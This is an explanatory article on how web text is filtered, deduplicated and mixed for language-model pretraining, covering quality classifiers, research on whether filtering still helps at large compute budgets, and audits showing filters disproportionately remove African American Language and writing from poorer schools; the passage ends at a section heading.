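# How data filtering, deduplication and mixture choices shape what language models learn

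## What happens to text between the web and a language model?

A language model is a program that predicts text. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which developers adjust it to better predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, called a corpus. Recent corpora contain trillions of tokens. Most of the text comes from the web, and most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Before training, developers usually convert the pages to plain text, discard most of it, remove repeated passages and decide how much of each source to use. These steps, together called curation, determine which text a model is trained on, and so affect which varieties of language it handles well, what text it can reproduce from memory, what information it learns and how it behaves.

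Researchers judge the outcome by loss and by benchmarks. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that comes next. The loss there is −ln *p*, and the model's loss on a text is the average over all positions. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports a loss of about 10.8 for random guessing with its set of tokens. The best model in the paper reached 3.37, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 29 equally likely tokens. Benchmarks are sets of test questions with known answers. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Developers usually average the scores from several such tests.

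### One page through the pipeline

A running club's web page might contain three paragraphs about Sunday's race, a table of results, some banter in the comments, a menu bar and a cookie notice. Pipelines differ in the order and detail of their steps, but *FLUX* (2026) describes their core design as largely homogeneous. Most would process this page roughly as follows.

The page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to build the display, and an extractor has to separate the race report from the menu. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version of every page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that this version kept too much menu and boilerplate text, and that training on text from a dedicated extractor produced a better model. Extractors also differ in what they keep. jusText looks for full sentences and generally drops tables, so the club's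 results may be lost before any filter runs, while resiliparse keeps the cells and separates them with spaces. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common extractors over the same pages and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters, only 39% did so under more than one extractor.

Language identification comes next in many pipelines. A small classifier, most often built with the fastText library, uses short runs of letters to estimate the probability that a page is in English. The developer sets the minimum probability for keeping a page. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) lists thresholds of 0.99 for C4, an early and still widely used web corpus, 0.65 for the later RefinedWeb and 0.5 for Dolma, where the filter still removed 61.7% of web pages. C4 used a different classifier,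 so its threshold is not strictly comparable. Speed matters more than accuracy at this step. FastText handles about 1,000 documents a second on one processor core, and more accurate systems require more computation.

Language identification is less accurate for some languages and kinds of text than for others. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had speakers of 109 language varieties label lines of web text, then tested eight identification models. They found that existing tests overstate accuracy on web text for many languages. They also note that even within English, these models do worse on social media and on non-standard varieties.

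Rule-based filters then remove documents using simple counts. The most copied set of rules comes from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model. Its rules discard a document with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, or with more than one "#" or ellipsis for every ten words. A repetition filter discards a document if too large a share of its lines, paragraphs or short word sequences are duplicates. A stop-word filter requires at least two occurrences from a list of very common words: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". *FineWeb2* (2025) explains that text without such words is probably boilerplate, gibberish or in a language that the classifier misidentified. Rules of this kind take little compute but don't account for what a document says. For example, Penedo and colleagues added a rule that removes any document in which at least 67%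 of the lines are shorter than 30 characters, which would exclude a page consisting mostly of race results.

A quality classifier scores documents by their resemblance to a reference set of text that the developer has chosen as examples of good writing. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained one on about 400,000 documents, half of them instruction-style answers and popular Reddit explanations and the rest ordinary web text. They used it to score web documents and kept the top 10%. The resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has become a standard point of comparison.

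Toxicity filters remove text that a word list or a classifier marks as hateful, sexual or otherwise offensive. The corpus *AICC* (2025) uses blocklists of web addresses and keywords. C4's developers dropped every page with any word on a public list of obscenities, so a single swear word under the race report would have excluded the whole page. According to Albalak and colleagues, RefinedWeb's developers warned that such lists also catch legal and medical pages.

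Next, deduplication removes exact and near copies. If a regional federation reposted the club's report, only one version remains, chosen at random or by crawl date. Finally, the developer sets mixture weights, the share of training tokens drawn from each source. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, web pages make up 76% of the pretraining mix, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%.

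The extractor and the rules may not remain separate steps. *ReScraper* (2026) replaces both with one small language model that reads the HTML directly.

### How much text survives

Mohri and colleagues studied whether filtering still helps once models and computing budgets grow large enough. As part of that work, they applied standard filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and reported the share of tokens each filter kept.

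| What they applied to the sample | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| English filter alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition filter alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word filter alone | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules (the three filters above and similar ones) | 13% |
| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline (RefinedWeb rules, deduplication, quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The rates for the English, repetition and stop-word filters come from separate tests, each on the whole sample. Multiplying them does not give the share of pages that pass all three, because the filters overlap. A page in Japanese, for example, fails both the English filter and the stop-word filter. The product of the three rates is 6.4%, but the RefinedWeb rules, which include all three filters and others, leave 13%.

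Because of this overlap, the amount of text a filter is recorded as removing depends on when it runs. *Olmo 3* gives a count for every step. Of 252.6 billion documents, the length rules removed 40%, the symbol rules 22%, the repetition rules 13%, and the English filter 2.4%. The developers ran the English filter late because it was slow. By then about 51 billion documents were left, and the earlier rules had presumably removed much of the non-English text. *Olmo 3* counts documents and Mohri and colleagues count tokens, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the difference in units is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 2.4% and the 71.8% that the English filter removes when it runs alone. The order of these filters does not change the final corpus, as the developers point out, but it makes the log a poor guide to the effect of language identification.

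### Choosing a threshold by benchmark score

Developers have to test filtering thresholds, such as a minimum of 50 words or a 0.65 probability that a document is in English, because no theory determines them. They can read samples of what a rule keeps and discards, but they now mostly train models on the filtered data and compare them.

Penedo and colleagues documented in unusual detail how they chose the filters for their corpus, FineWeb. For each candidate version, they trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), typically on 28 billion tokens, and held everything except the data constant. They averaged the scores on eight benchmarks and kept the version that did better. To find new rules, they computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse corpus, looked for values at which the two differed, and chose 16 candidate thresholds. Three,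 including the short-line rule, passed the training tests. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. In total, the team trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 hours of computing on high-end processors.

Li, Fang and colleagues chose their 10% cut-off the same way. Keeping the top 10%, 15% or 20% of documents gave scores of 41.0, 39.8 and 38.7 on a 22-task average, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score. They also compared ten curation methods across model sizes and found that results at smaller scales had correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 with results at the 7-billion-parameter scale. This is good evidence that small models are a fair guide to larger ones. They had less evidence on noise, and say they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs. Li, Gardner and colleagues later repeated some small runs three times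 and found standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0 points on a later version of the same score. If larger models vary about as much, the 1.2-point difference between the 10% and 15% cut-offs could be due to noise.

A more basic limit is that the procedure measures only what the benchmarks test, and developers choose benchmarks partly for convenience. Penedo and colleagues wanted benchmarks on which small models beat chance and scores varied little between runs. CruxEval tests whether a model can predict what a piece of code will do. The *Olmo 3* team described this ability as relevant and unique, but removed the test from its average during a later training stage because it was too noisy. This is sensible experimental practice, but it means that an ability can be left out of the score that guides decisions because it is hard to measure. Li, Fang and colleagues say their testbed still has to cover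 fairness, multilinguality and safety.

Models trained on text from different extractors can have similar average benchmark scores but differ widely on questions about tables. On standard benchmarks, 7-billion-parameter models trained on text from resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText averaged 42.6, 41.9 and 41.2, close enough for most developers to treat the tools as interchangeable. Li, Gardner and colleagues then ran each extractor on web pages with data tables and made the output 20% of the training mix. On questions about tables, the models scored 11.9, 3.7 and 1.6.

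FineWeb-Edu is a similar case. Penedo and colleagues made it by keeping only the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational, and scores on MMLU rose from 33% to 37%. They also measured how well the models predicted text from many separate sources, which showed differences that the benchmark average would not have revealed. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia and academic papers but worse on Reddit, 4chan and a collection of tweets in African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans.

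The discarded text could serve as a second check, but developers seldom keep or describe it. Penedo and colleagues did examine theirs after deduplicating 96 snapshots of Common Crawl against one another, which removed about 90% of one snapshot from 2013. They deduplicated the removed part separately and trained a model on it. To their surprise, it beat a model trained on the part they had kept. The kept text turned out to contain more advertisements and lists of keywords, and they changed their deduplication procedure.

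### Removal, change and cause

Claims about data curation often conflate three questions that require different kinds of evidence: what text a filter removed, how the model changed, and whether the removal caused the change.

Researchers can count what a filter removes if someone kept the rejected text or at least labelled it. The *Olmo 3* log records that the length rules removed 103.4 billion documents, but that total doesn't show who wrote them or what they were about. The RedPajama v2 corpus includes 84 unfiltered snapshots with quality labels, so anyone can apply a filter and read what it would have removed. Even a complete inventory of the removed text would not show how removing it affects a model.

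Researchers have to measure an ability to find out whether it changed, and they need an ablation to attribute the change to a particular choice. An ablation is an experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without that choice. The table experiment comes close to answering all three questions because the source pages and training recipe were the same, jusText is known to drop tables, and the gaps of 8 and 10 points are far larger than the usual noise.

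The two models in the FineWeb-Edu comparison differed only in their data, so the educational filter as a whole very probably caused the poorer fit to AAL tweets, but it is unclear which removals were responsible. The filter may have discarded writing in AAL in particular, or informal writing of every sort, as the parallel losses on Reddit and 4chan suggest. Distinguishing between these explanations would require restoring only the AAL text and training again.

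Models already in public use usually have no such comparison. Nobody outside the developer has a version trained without the filter, and models from different developers differ in architecture, computing budget and training settings as well as in data. That is why Li, Fang and colleagues fixed the training recipe in their testbed. Researchers can therefore measure a weakness in a released model well and still only guess whether data curation caused it.

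## What does a quality classifier select, and when does filtering help?

Quality classifiers usually remove a larger share of the text than any other step in a pipeline. The DCLM-Baseline classifier removed 90% of the documents that had passed the earlier steps, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier removed about 91% of the tokens in FineWeb. Most of these classifiers estimate how likely a document is to have come from a set of examples that the developer chose, which is a narrower criterion than "high quality", the developers' term for the remaining text.

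### From a reference set to a score

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) described the usual procedure, outlined below, and then tested what it selects.

1. The developer chooses a reference set, such as Wikipedia articles, and draws an equally large random sample of ordinary web documents.
2. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers, so that similar documents get similar lists. Nait Saada and colleagues used 384 numbers per document. The DCLM classifier, built with fastText, works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
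3. The developer trains a binary classifier, typically a logistic regression, to tell the two groups apart.
4. The classifier gives every document in the web pool a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the document came from the reference set.
5. The developer scores a sample of the pool to find the cut-off that a chosen fraction *k* of documents exceeds, and keeps the documents above it.

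The classifier's training labels mark which documents belong to the reference set but not what makes them good, so it can use any feature that separates them from the other documents. Li, Fang and colleagues noticed this risk when they tried Wikipedia as a reference set. Nine in ten articles contain the heading "See Also" or "References", so a classifier could have done well by detecting those words alone. The researchers deleted the headings before training the classifier.

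### The score is a ratio

It is natural to assume that the top-scoring documents are those most typical of the reference set. A short derivation in Nait Saada and colleagues shows why they need not be. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the reference set (HQ for "high quality") and p_LQ(x) the probability of drawing it from the web ("low quality"). The classifier trains on equal numbers of each, so the odds are even before it has any information about a document. For an ideal classifier, Bayes' rule then gives the score:

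s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Dividing top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) is the ratio p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x). The score rises with the ratio, so ranking documents by either gives the same order. A document can therefore score highly because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web.

Suppose the reference set is Wikipedia, and compare a footballer's biography with an article about a species of moss. The frequencies here are invented.

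| | Per million reference documents | Per million web documents | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footballer's biography | 40 | 20 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Moss article | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |

The biography ranks first by likelihood alone, since it is four times as common in the reference set as the moss article, but the moss article ranks first by ratio because the web has so little like it. A cut-off at a ratio of 5 would remove the biography.

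The filter keeps documents above the cut-off in proportion to their frequency on the web, p_LQ(x), which equals p_HQ(x)/r(x). Even with a perfect classifier, the filtered corpus therefore differs from the reference set. It lacks all documents with a ratio below the cut-off and underrepresents those with the highest ratios.

### What changes as the filter tightens

Nait Saada and colleagues tested this on RedPajama v2, a pool of 32 trillion tokens, with five reference sets. For each set, they kept various fractions of the pool and trained 350-million-parameter models on about 8 billion tokens. Even the top 1% of the pool would supply roughly 40 times the tokens a run needed, so no run had to repeat text.

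Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. Accuracy dipped at the strictest settings only when the reference set was mathematical web pages, probably because the selected text had become too specialised.

They then measured each model's loss on the reference set itself. If filtering worked by finding text that resembles the reference set, this loss should have fallen as the filter tightened. For four of the five sets, it fell and then rose again. For two of these, OpenOrca (tasks with answers written by GPT models) and KnowledgePile (a million documents gathered for their specialist knowledge), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool did. Loss and accuracy improved together only when the reference set was the ARC-Easy questions themselves.

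Their explanation is that the classifier in effect filters the reference set too. To check, they sorted KnowledgePile into ten groups by score. As the filter tightened, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. Averaging all ten groups gives the U-shaped curve. The low-scoring documents look like ordinary web text, as the footballer's biography does, and losing them doesn't seem to hurt benchmark scores. When the team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on the top tenth alone, its ARC-Easy accuracy improved, but the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile brought no improvement.

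A comparison with importance sampling supports this account. Importance sampling picks web documents so that the selection matches the mix of topics and styles in the reference set, which is what many people assume a quality classifier does. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on the importance-sampled data had lower loss on OpenOrca than models trained on the classifier's selection, but worse benchmark accuracy. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, importance sampling gave better accuracy too, as one would expect when the reference set comes from a benchmark used in the evaluation.

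Nait Saada and colleagues also argue that classifier-selected text can beat the reference set even when the reference set is large enough to train on. No real reference set is that large, so they built a substitute. They used OpenOrca as the reference set to select the top 20% of the pool, then used that 20% as the reference set to select a top 1%. The model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for the model trained on the 20%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the substitute was itself loosely filtered web text and their earlier experiments had already shown that a stricter filter usually raises accuracy.

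Their most direct test of whether the classifier measures "quality" uses the intuition that training on clean text should help a model predict even dirty text better than training on dirty text does. They first built an artificial quality scale by scrambling the token order in a growing share of documents. Models trained on less scrambled corpora mostly did predict the more scrambled corpora better than models trained on the more scrambled text. The classifier's scores showed no such order. When they divided the web pool into bands by score, models trained on the middle bands predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those bands themselves, possibly because the middle is more diverse. They conclude that the method is mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and that what it treats as quality is alignment with benchmarks.

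Real classifiers also pick up features unrelated to content. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web documents, and the classifier trained on it gave short documents higher scores. Adjusting the lengths in the reference set did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the team gave the classifier equally short web examples. The reference set's name alone gives no reason to suspect that the filter was removing long documents.

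### What each reference set rewards

Developers in the GPT-3 era chose sources that people had already selected in some way. OpenAI's classifier for GPT-3 used Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. Many of those pages were news articles. Google used Wikipedia and books for GLaM and PaLM, and Meta used Wikipedia for LLaMA. Classifiers built this way give high scores to formal, edited prose.

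Li, Fang and colleagues instead chose questions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, and from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5). They paired each Reddit question with its highest-scoring answer, or the longest of these if scores were tied. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on the top 10% of web documents ranked by four classifiers.

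| Reference set | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (close to GPT-3's) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (an open imitation of WebText) | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The choice of reference set changed the average score by up to 6.3 points, nearly three times the effect of loosening the threshold from 10% to 20%, and far more than the usual noise between runs. Most of the MMLU scores are too close to chance (25%) to distinguish the sets. Most of the benchmarks consist of questions and answers, so some of the gain probably comes from selecting text in the same format. Nait Saada and colleagues also found this reference set a good all-round choice, although no set came first on every benchmark. KnowledgePile, for example, shifted the selection towards text suited to knowledge tests such as ARC.

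For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, instead of using a reference set of this kind. They prompted it to add points one at a time. A page earned its first point for containing some basic information relevant to education, its third for being coherent and suitable for school use, and its fifth for being outstanding teaching material for primary or grade school, free of complex content. The team chose this low school level to keep the model from favouring research abstracts.

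Rating all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb with a 70-billion-parameter model would have taken a great deal of compute, so the team fitted a linear regression that predicts the rating from a page's embedding. They used 410,000 of the rated pages to fit it and the other 50,000 to check it. Scoring the whole corpus still took 6,000 hours on high-end processors. The team chose a threshold of 3 because higher thresholds improved results on knowledge tests but lowered them too much on benchmarks such as HellaSwag. At that threshold, the regression's F1 score, which accounts for both missed pages and false alarms, was 82% against the larger model's ratings.

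The ratio argument does not carry over directly to FineWeb-Edu, because its regression is trained to predict a rating rather than to separate a reference set from the web. Its scores depend on the rating prompt and how Llama applied it. In samples of 50,000 documents from each corpus, Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu contained a larger share of text on education, history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, finance, law, entertainment and travel. A clear explanation of a lease, for example, may score low because it is not school material, even though it is useful to many adults.

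Li, Fang and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge whether 499 web documents were good or bad for training a language model, with three judgements per document. The judges agreed with one another 71% of the time. How closely a filter matched their judgements had almost no relationship to how well models trained on the filtered text performed. The fastText classifiers that produced the best and worst models matched the human judgements about equally well. The closest match came from a filter that asked a language model whether each document was useful, but the model trained on its selections averaged about 28.5 on benchmarks, while those trained with several fastText classifiers exceeded 31. The sample was small and the judges were all AI researchers, but the results don't support the idea that benchmark-tuned filters select what informed readers would call good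 text.

### When computing power is the limit

All the training runs described so far had a fixed budget and far more web text than they could use. Every weak document in the training data then takes the place of a better one, so a filter that ranks documents even roughly by usefulness should help, and it generally does. In a recent example, *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) sorted documents into a tree of clusters, had a language model rate a sample from each cluster with the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and split any cluster whose ratings were mixed. Models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters, each trained on 172 billion tokens, did better across eight benchmarks when trained on the selected text than when trained on random samples of the same corpora.

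Even with a fixed budget, a filter can be too strict. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressive filtering with a classifier made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suggested that this happens because the classifier's score is only a proxy for usefulness, and selecting hard enough on a proxy eventually harms the real objective.

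How strictly to filter may depend on the amount of computation used for training. Researchers measure this in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. The best fraction was 3% below 10^21 FLOPs, 10% around 10^22 and 30% beyond 10^23. They suggest that small models need more selective data, while larger ones can learn from noisier but more varied text. The best fraction rose much more gradually when they kept the model size fixed and only trained for longer.

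Nait Saada and colleagues used ordinary quality classifiers to look for the trend that Mizrahi and colleagues reported, and found nothing clear after accounting for noise. They suspect the reported trend depends on extrapolation. The two teams also ranked documents differently and worked at different scales, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, include data quality as a number in the formula that predicts loss from model size and data volume. They corrupted training text by controlled amounts and found that a substantially smaller model could reach the same loss with cleaner data, though moderate corruption did limited damage. Controlled noise only crudely approximates the differences between a forum thread and an encyclopedia article, so the result is better evidence of how well models tolerate errors than of which web pages to keep.

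### When text is the limit

Strict filters leave little text, and the computation available for training has grown faster than the web. Developers can therefore either repeat the filtered text or loosen the filter. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that training for ten epochs on the strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline beat training for one epoch on a RefinedWeb-style corpus ten times its size, when they adjusted the training settings for repetition. They expected this advantage to disappear once data became much scarcer than computation.

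Mohri and colleagues studied the extreme case of that situation. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss that any model size and any number of training steps could reach. No one can do this for all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, with many epochs where needed. They measured average loss on three collections of English text: two of filtered web text (C4 and FineWeb-Edu) and one of synthetic text (Cosmopedia). None is raw web text, so if anything the test favoured the filters.

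The experiment on the 670-million-token sample compared the unfiltered text with five versions, each filtered by a different method: the English filter, the repetition filter, the stop-word filter, the RefinedWeb rules and the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline. For the 15-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never caught up with the first four, even after 100 billion training tokens, or roughly 150 epochs. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it overtook all five after enough training, and it did so sooner in larger models. As computation increased, unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best. The repetition filter alone did worse than at least two other versions at every level of computation.

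The DCLM-Baseline pipeline left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so few that any large model would exhaust them. To check whether this explained the result, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. The unfiltered sample still did better once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

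They then added two kinds of text that no developer would want. The first was random sequences of 10,000 invented nonsense words, each three to eight letters long. The second was additional web documents with their words shuffled. They used up to eight times as much shuffled text as original text.

Both random strings and shuffled text hurt the smallest model. As models grew, random strings did less damage, and a small amount helped slightly. Shuffled text helped more. At 330 million parameters, models trained on every shuffled mixture except the largest overtook the model trained on the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. This is probably because shuffled documents still show which words occur together. A scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" keeps "France" and "Paris" together, and the model would not otherwise have trained on these documents. The experiment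 shows that large models can learn something from very poor text when good text has run out, though a developer with more good text would still do better to use it.

### Would this hold for the whole web?

The samples were tiny compared with the 240-trillion-token pool they came from, so Mohri and colleagues measured how the crossing point moves as the sample grows. These runs compared unfiltered text only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text won after about one epoch on the 670-million-token sample, three on a 2-billion-token sample and ten on a 10-billion-token sample. An 80-million-parameter model reached a crossing point on the smallest sample but never did on the largest. Reaching the crossing point with a larger pool therefore takes both a larger model and more training. Loss can start to rise again beyond about 100 epochs, so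 a model that is too small may never reach it.

They fitted two scaling laws to these crossing points, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four epochs. Both put the crossing point for the whole pool near 10^30 FLOPs. The paper estimates that the largest pretraining runs so far used about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, 2,000 times less, and cites a forecast that they will reach 10^29 by 2030. Under the same formula for computation, a model trained for four epochs on 240 trillion tokens with 10^30 FLOPs would have about 170 trillion parameters.

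The two laws fit their data closely, but the prediction extrapolates them to a pool 24,000 times larger than any sample in the experiments. Several things could shift the crossing point. Small random samples contain few of the duplicates that fill the full archive. The pool ends before 2023, so it holds little AI-generated text. The models were all dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Mohri and colleagues note that such designs may be less stable on poor data. The 10^30 figure is best read as evidence that the optimal amount of filtering falls as compute budgets rise, and that some filtering still helps for any run in the near future.

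### Why a large model might tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text with parts that do not interfere with those it uses for good text. They illustrate this with a linear model trained on a mix of useful and junk tasks whose inputs never overlap. The model's rank *r* is the number of independent input-output patterns it can hold. Each pattern in the data has a strength σ, which is greater when its task occurs more often. The model's lowest possible error is the unavoidable noise plus the sum of σ² over all patterns beyond the strongest *r*.

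If the data contain one junk pattern of strength 2 and one useful pattern of strength 1, a rank-1 model minimises its total error by learning the junk. This leaves an extra error of 1² = 1, all on the useful task. A rank-2 model learns both patterns, so the junk adds no error. This agrees with the contrast between the 15-million-parameter model and the larger ones. However, language models are not linear, and real junk overlaps with real text, so the result makes the idea plausible but does not show that language models behave this way.

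Capacity is no protection against text that looks normal and is wrong. A model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital, however large it is. A second derivation in the paper says when a filter would help in such a case. It assumes that a large, well-trained model gives an answer a probability equal to that answer's share among similar training examples. Let P be the share of those examples that are right. Let R be the rate at which the filter keeps wrong examples, divided by the rate at which it keeps right ones. Filtering then lowers the loss on the right answer by

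−ln(P + (1 − P) × R)

Filtering reduces the loss only if R is below 1, meaning the filter keeps wrong examples less often than right ones. If it keeps wrong examples half as often, the loss falls by 0.05 when 90% of the examples are right and by 0.29 when only 50% are. If it keeps wrong examples twice as often, the loss rises by 0.10 in the 90% case.

A quality classifier learns to distinguish the wording of encyclopedias, tutorials or school material from that of ordinary web pages, so a false statement in the right style can pass. The classifier isn't directly trained to lower R, but it may do so indirectly if carefully written pages also tend to be more accurate. None of these experiments measured that.

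To find out how common false statements are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents that shared keywords with MMLU questions and had a language model judge whether each one supported or contradicted the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23. For world religions, they found no contradicting documents. These ratios are reassuring for the four subjects checked, which the team chose partly because their keywords are rare. The ratios could be quite different for topics that attract deliberate misinformation.

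### What average loss leaves out

The case for unfiltered text rests mainly on average loss, which can hide large changes in small parts of the text. If one kind of writing makes up one token in a thousand and the loss on it rises by 1, the average rises by only 0.001. In Mohri and colleagues' data, the model trained with added shuffled text had a lower loss over whole documents, but this advantage disappeared on the opening tokens, because at the first token nothing indicates whether a document will be in normal order. They consider this unimportant in practice, which is reasonable for first tokens, but they found it only by measuring those tokens separately.

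The choice of test text also limits what low loss shows. C4 excludes every page with a word from its obscenity list, and FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia consist largely of educational prose. Low loss on these collections gives little information about how a model handles other languages or how often it produces abuse. It also doesn't show how much training text the model can reproduce verbatim, which is a concern after a hundred epochs.

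Averages that seem to favour filtering can also hide losses on some subjects. The FineWeb-Edu model predicted Wikipedia better overall than the FineWeb model did, but not on every subject. For each subject, Penedo and colleagues report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens at each step. On mathematics and logic, perplexity fell from 12.7 with FineWeb to 9.9 with FineWeb-Edu, and on the natural and physical sciences from 12.9 to 10.5. On sports and recreation it rose from 11.3 to 14.7, and on arts and entertainment from 13.7 to 19.0. All of these pages come from the same carefully edited encyclopedia, so the filter made the model worse at predicting well-written text on subjects that schools teach less. An average is even more likely to hide losses on dialects and other kinds of writing that are rare on the web.

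## Whose writing do filters remove?

Researchers study how filters treat dialects and other rare kinds of writing by running a filter on text whose authors or subjects they know something about. They then compare retention rates, the share of each group's text that the filter keeps. Common Crawl doesn't record who wrote a page, so every audit needs a substitute for that information. Researchers have used the dialect of the text, the neighbourhood of a school, the description on a website's "about" page and the names of people in a sentence. How much an audit can establish depends largely on how good its substitute is.

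### The C4 blocklist

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that C4's obscenity blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American Language (AAL). Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later used a dialect classifier to compare C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The classifier labelled 447,032 of the roughly 395 million documents in that version as AAL, compared with 280,604 of the 365 million in C4. The blocklist therefore removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled as AAL.

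The classifier makes many mistakes, but they probably don't explain this gap. Three native speakers of AAL read a sample of the labelled texts for Deas and colleagues and found AAL more often in the texts the blocklist removed than in those it kept. If anything, the share of real AAL that the blocklist removed is higher than 37%.

The blocklist partly worked. The three readers judged the removed texts inappropriate for a language model to generate, or likely to reinforce stereotypes, more often than the remaining texts. But they also judged 29% of the remaining texts inappropriate and 25% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Many of these contained swear words that the writers had respelled or masked with asterisks, which a list of exact words can't catch. The percentages are rough because the readers hardly agreed with one another on either question.

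The blocklist also changed which features of AAL appear in the corpus. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent AAL feature in the version without the blocklist but much less prominent in C4. Deas and colleagues suggest that the filter may affect people differently depending on their region and class, since usage varies among speakers.

### High school newspapers

A quality classifier can favour some writers over others even without a list of forbidden words. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from its published description, with OpenWebText in place of WebText. They tested it on US high school newspapers, which provide a single kind of writing from many different places. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 schools published between 2010 and 2019, and matched the schools to census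 and education data.

Schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas received higher scores. The team ran a regression on 968 schools to separate these factors. Other things being equal, each of the following went with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score:

- an urban share of the county's population 14 points higher
- a share of adults with college degrees 17 points higher
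- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

Each effect is modest, but they add up. One school might be in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and another in a wholly rural county where 15% do. If the first also has four times as many students and its local homes cost four times as much, the regression predicts a score about 13 points higher. But all the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so they predict any single newspaper's score poorly.

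Part of the difference may come from what students write about. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The comparison of schools didn't control for topic, so it can't separate the effect of topic from the effect of writing style.

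Even if schools with more money produce better writing, the classifier probably doesn't rank school newspapers mainly by merit, because it is insensitive to other people's standards of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues had no independent grades for the newspapers, but they tested the classifier on other texts that people had judged. Its scores for 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question affected the scores far more. Essays on one question, whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, scored 67 points above essays on the baseline question. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received indistinguishable scores, and Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

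The sample covers only schools that used one company's website template, which probably excludes the poorest schools and some of the richest.

### What website owners say about themselves

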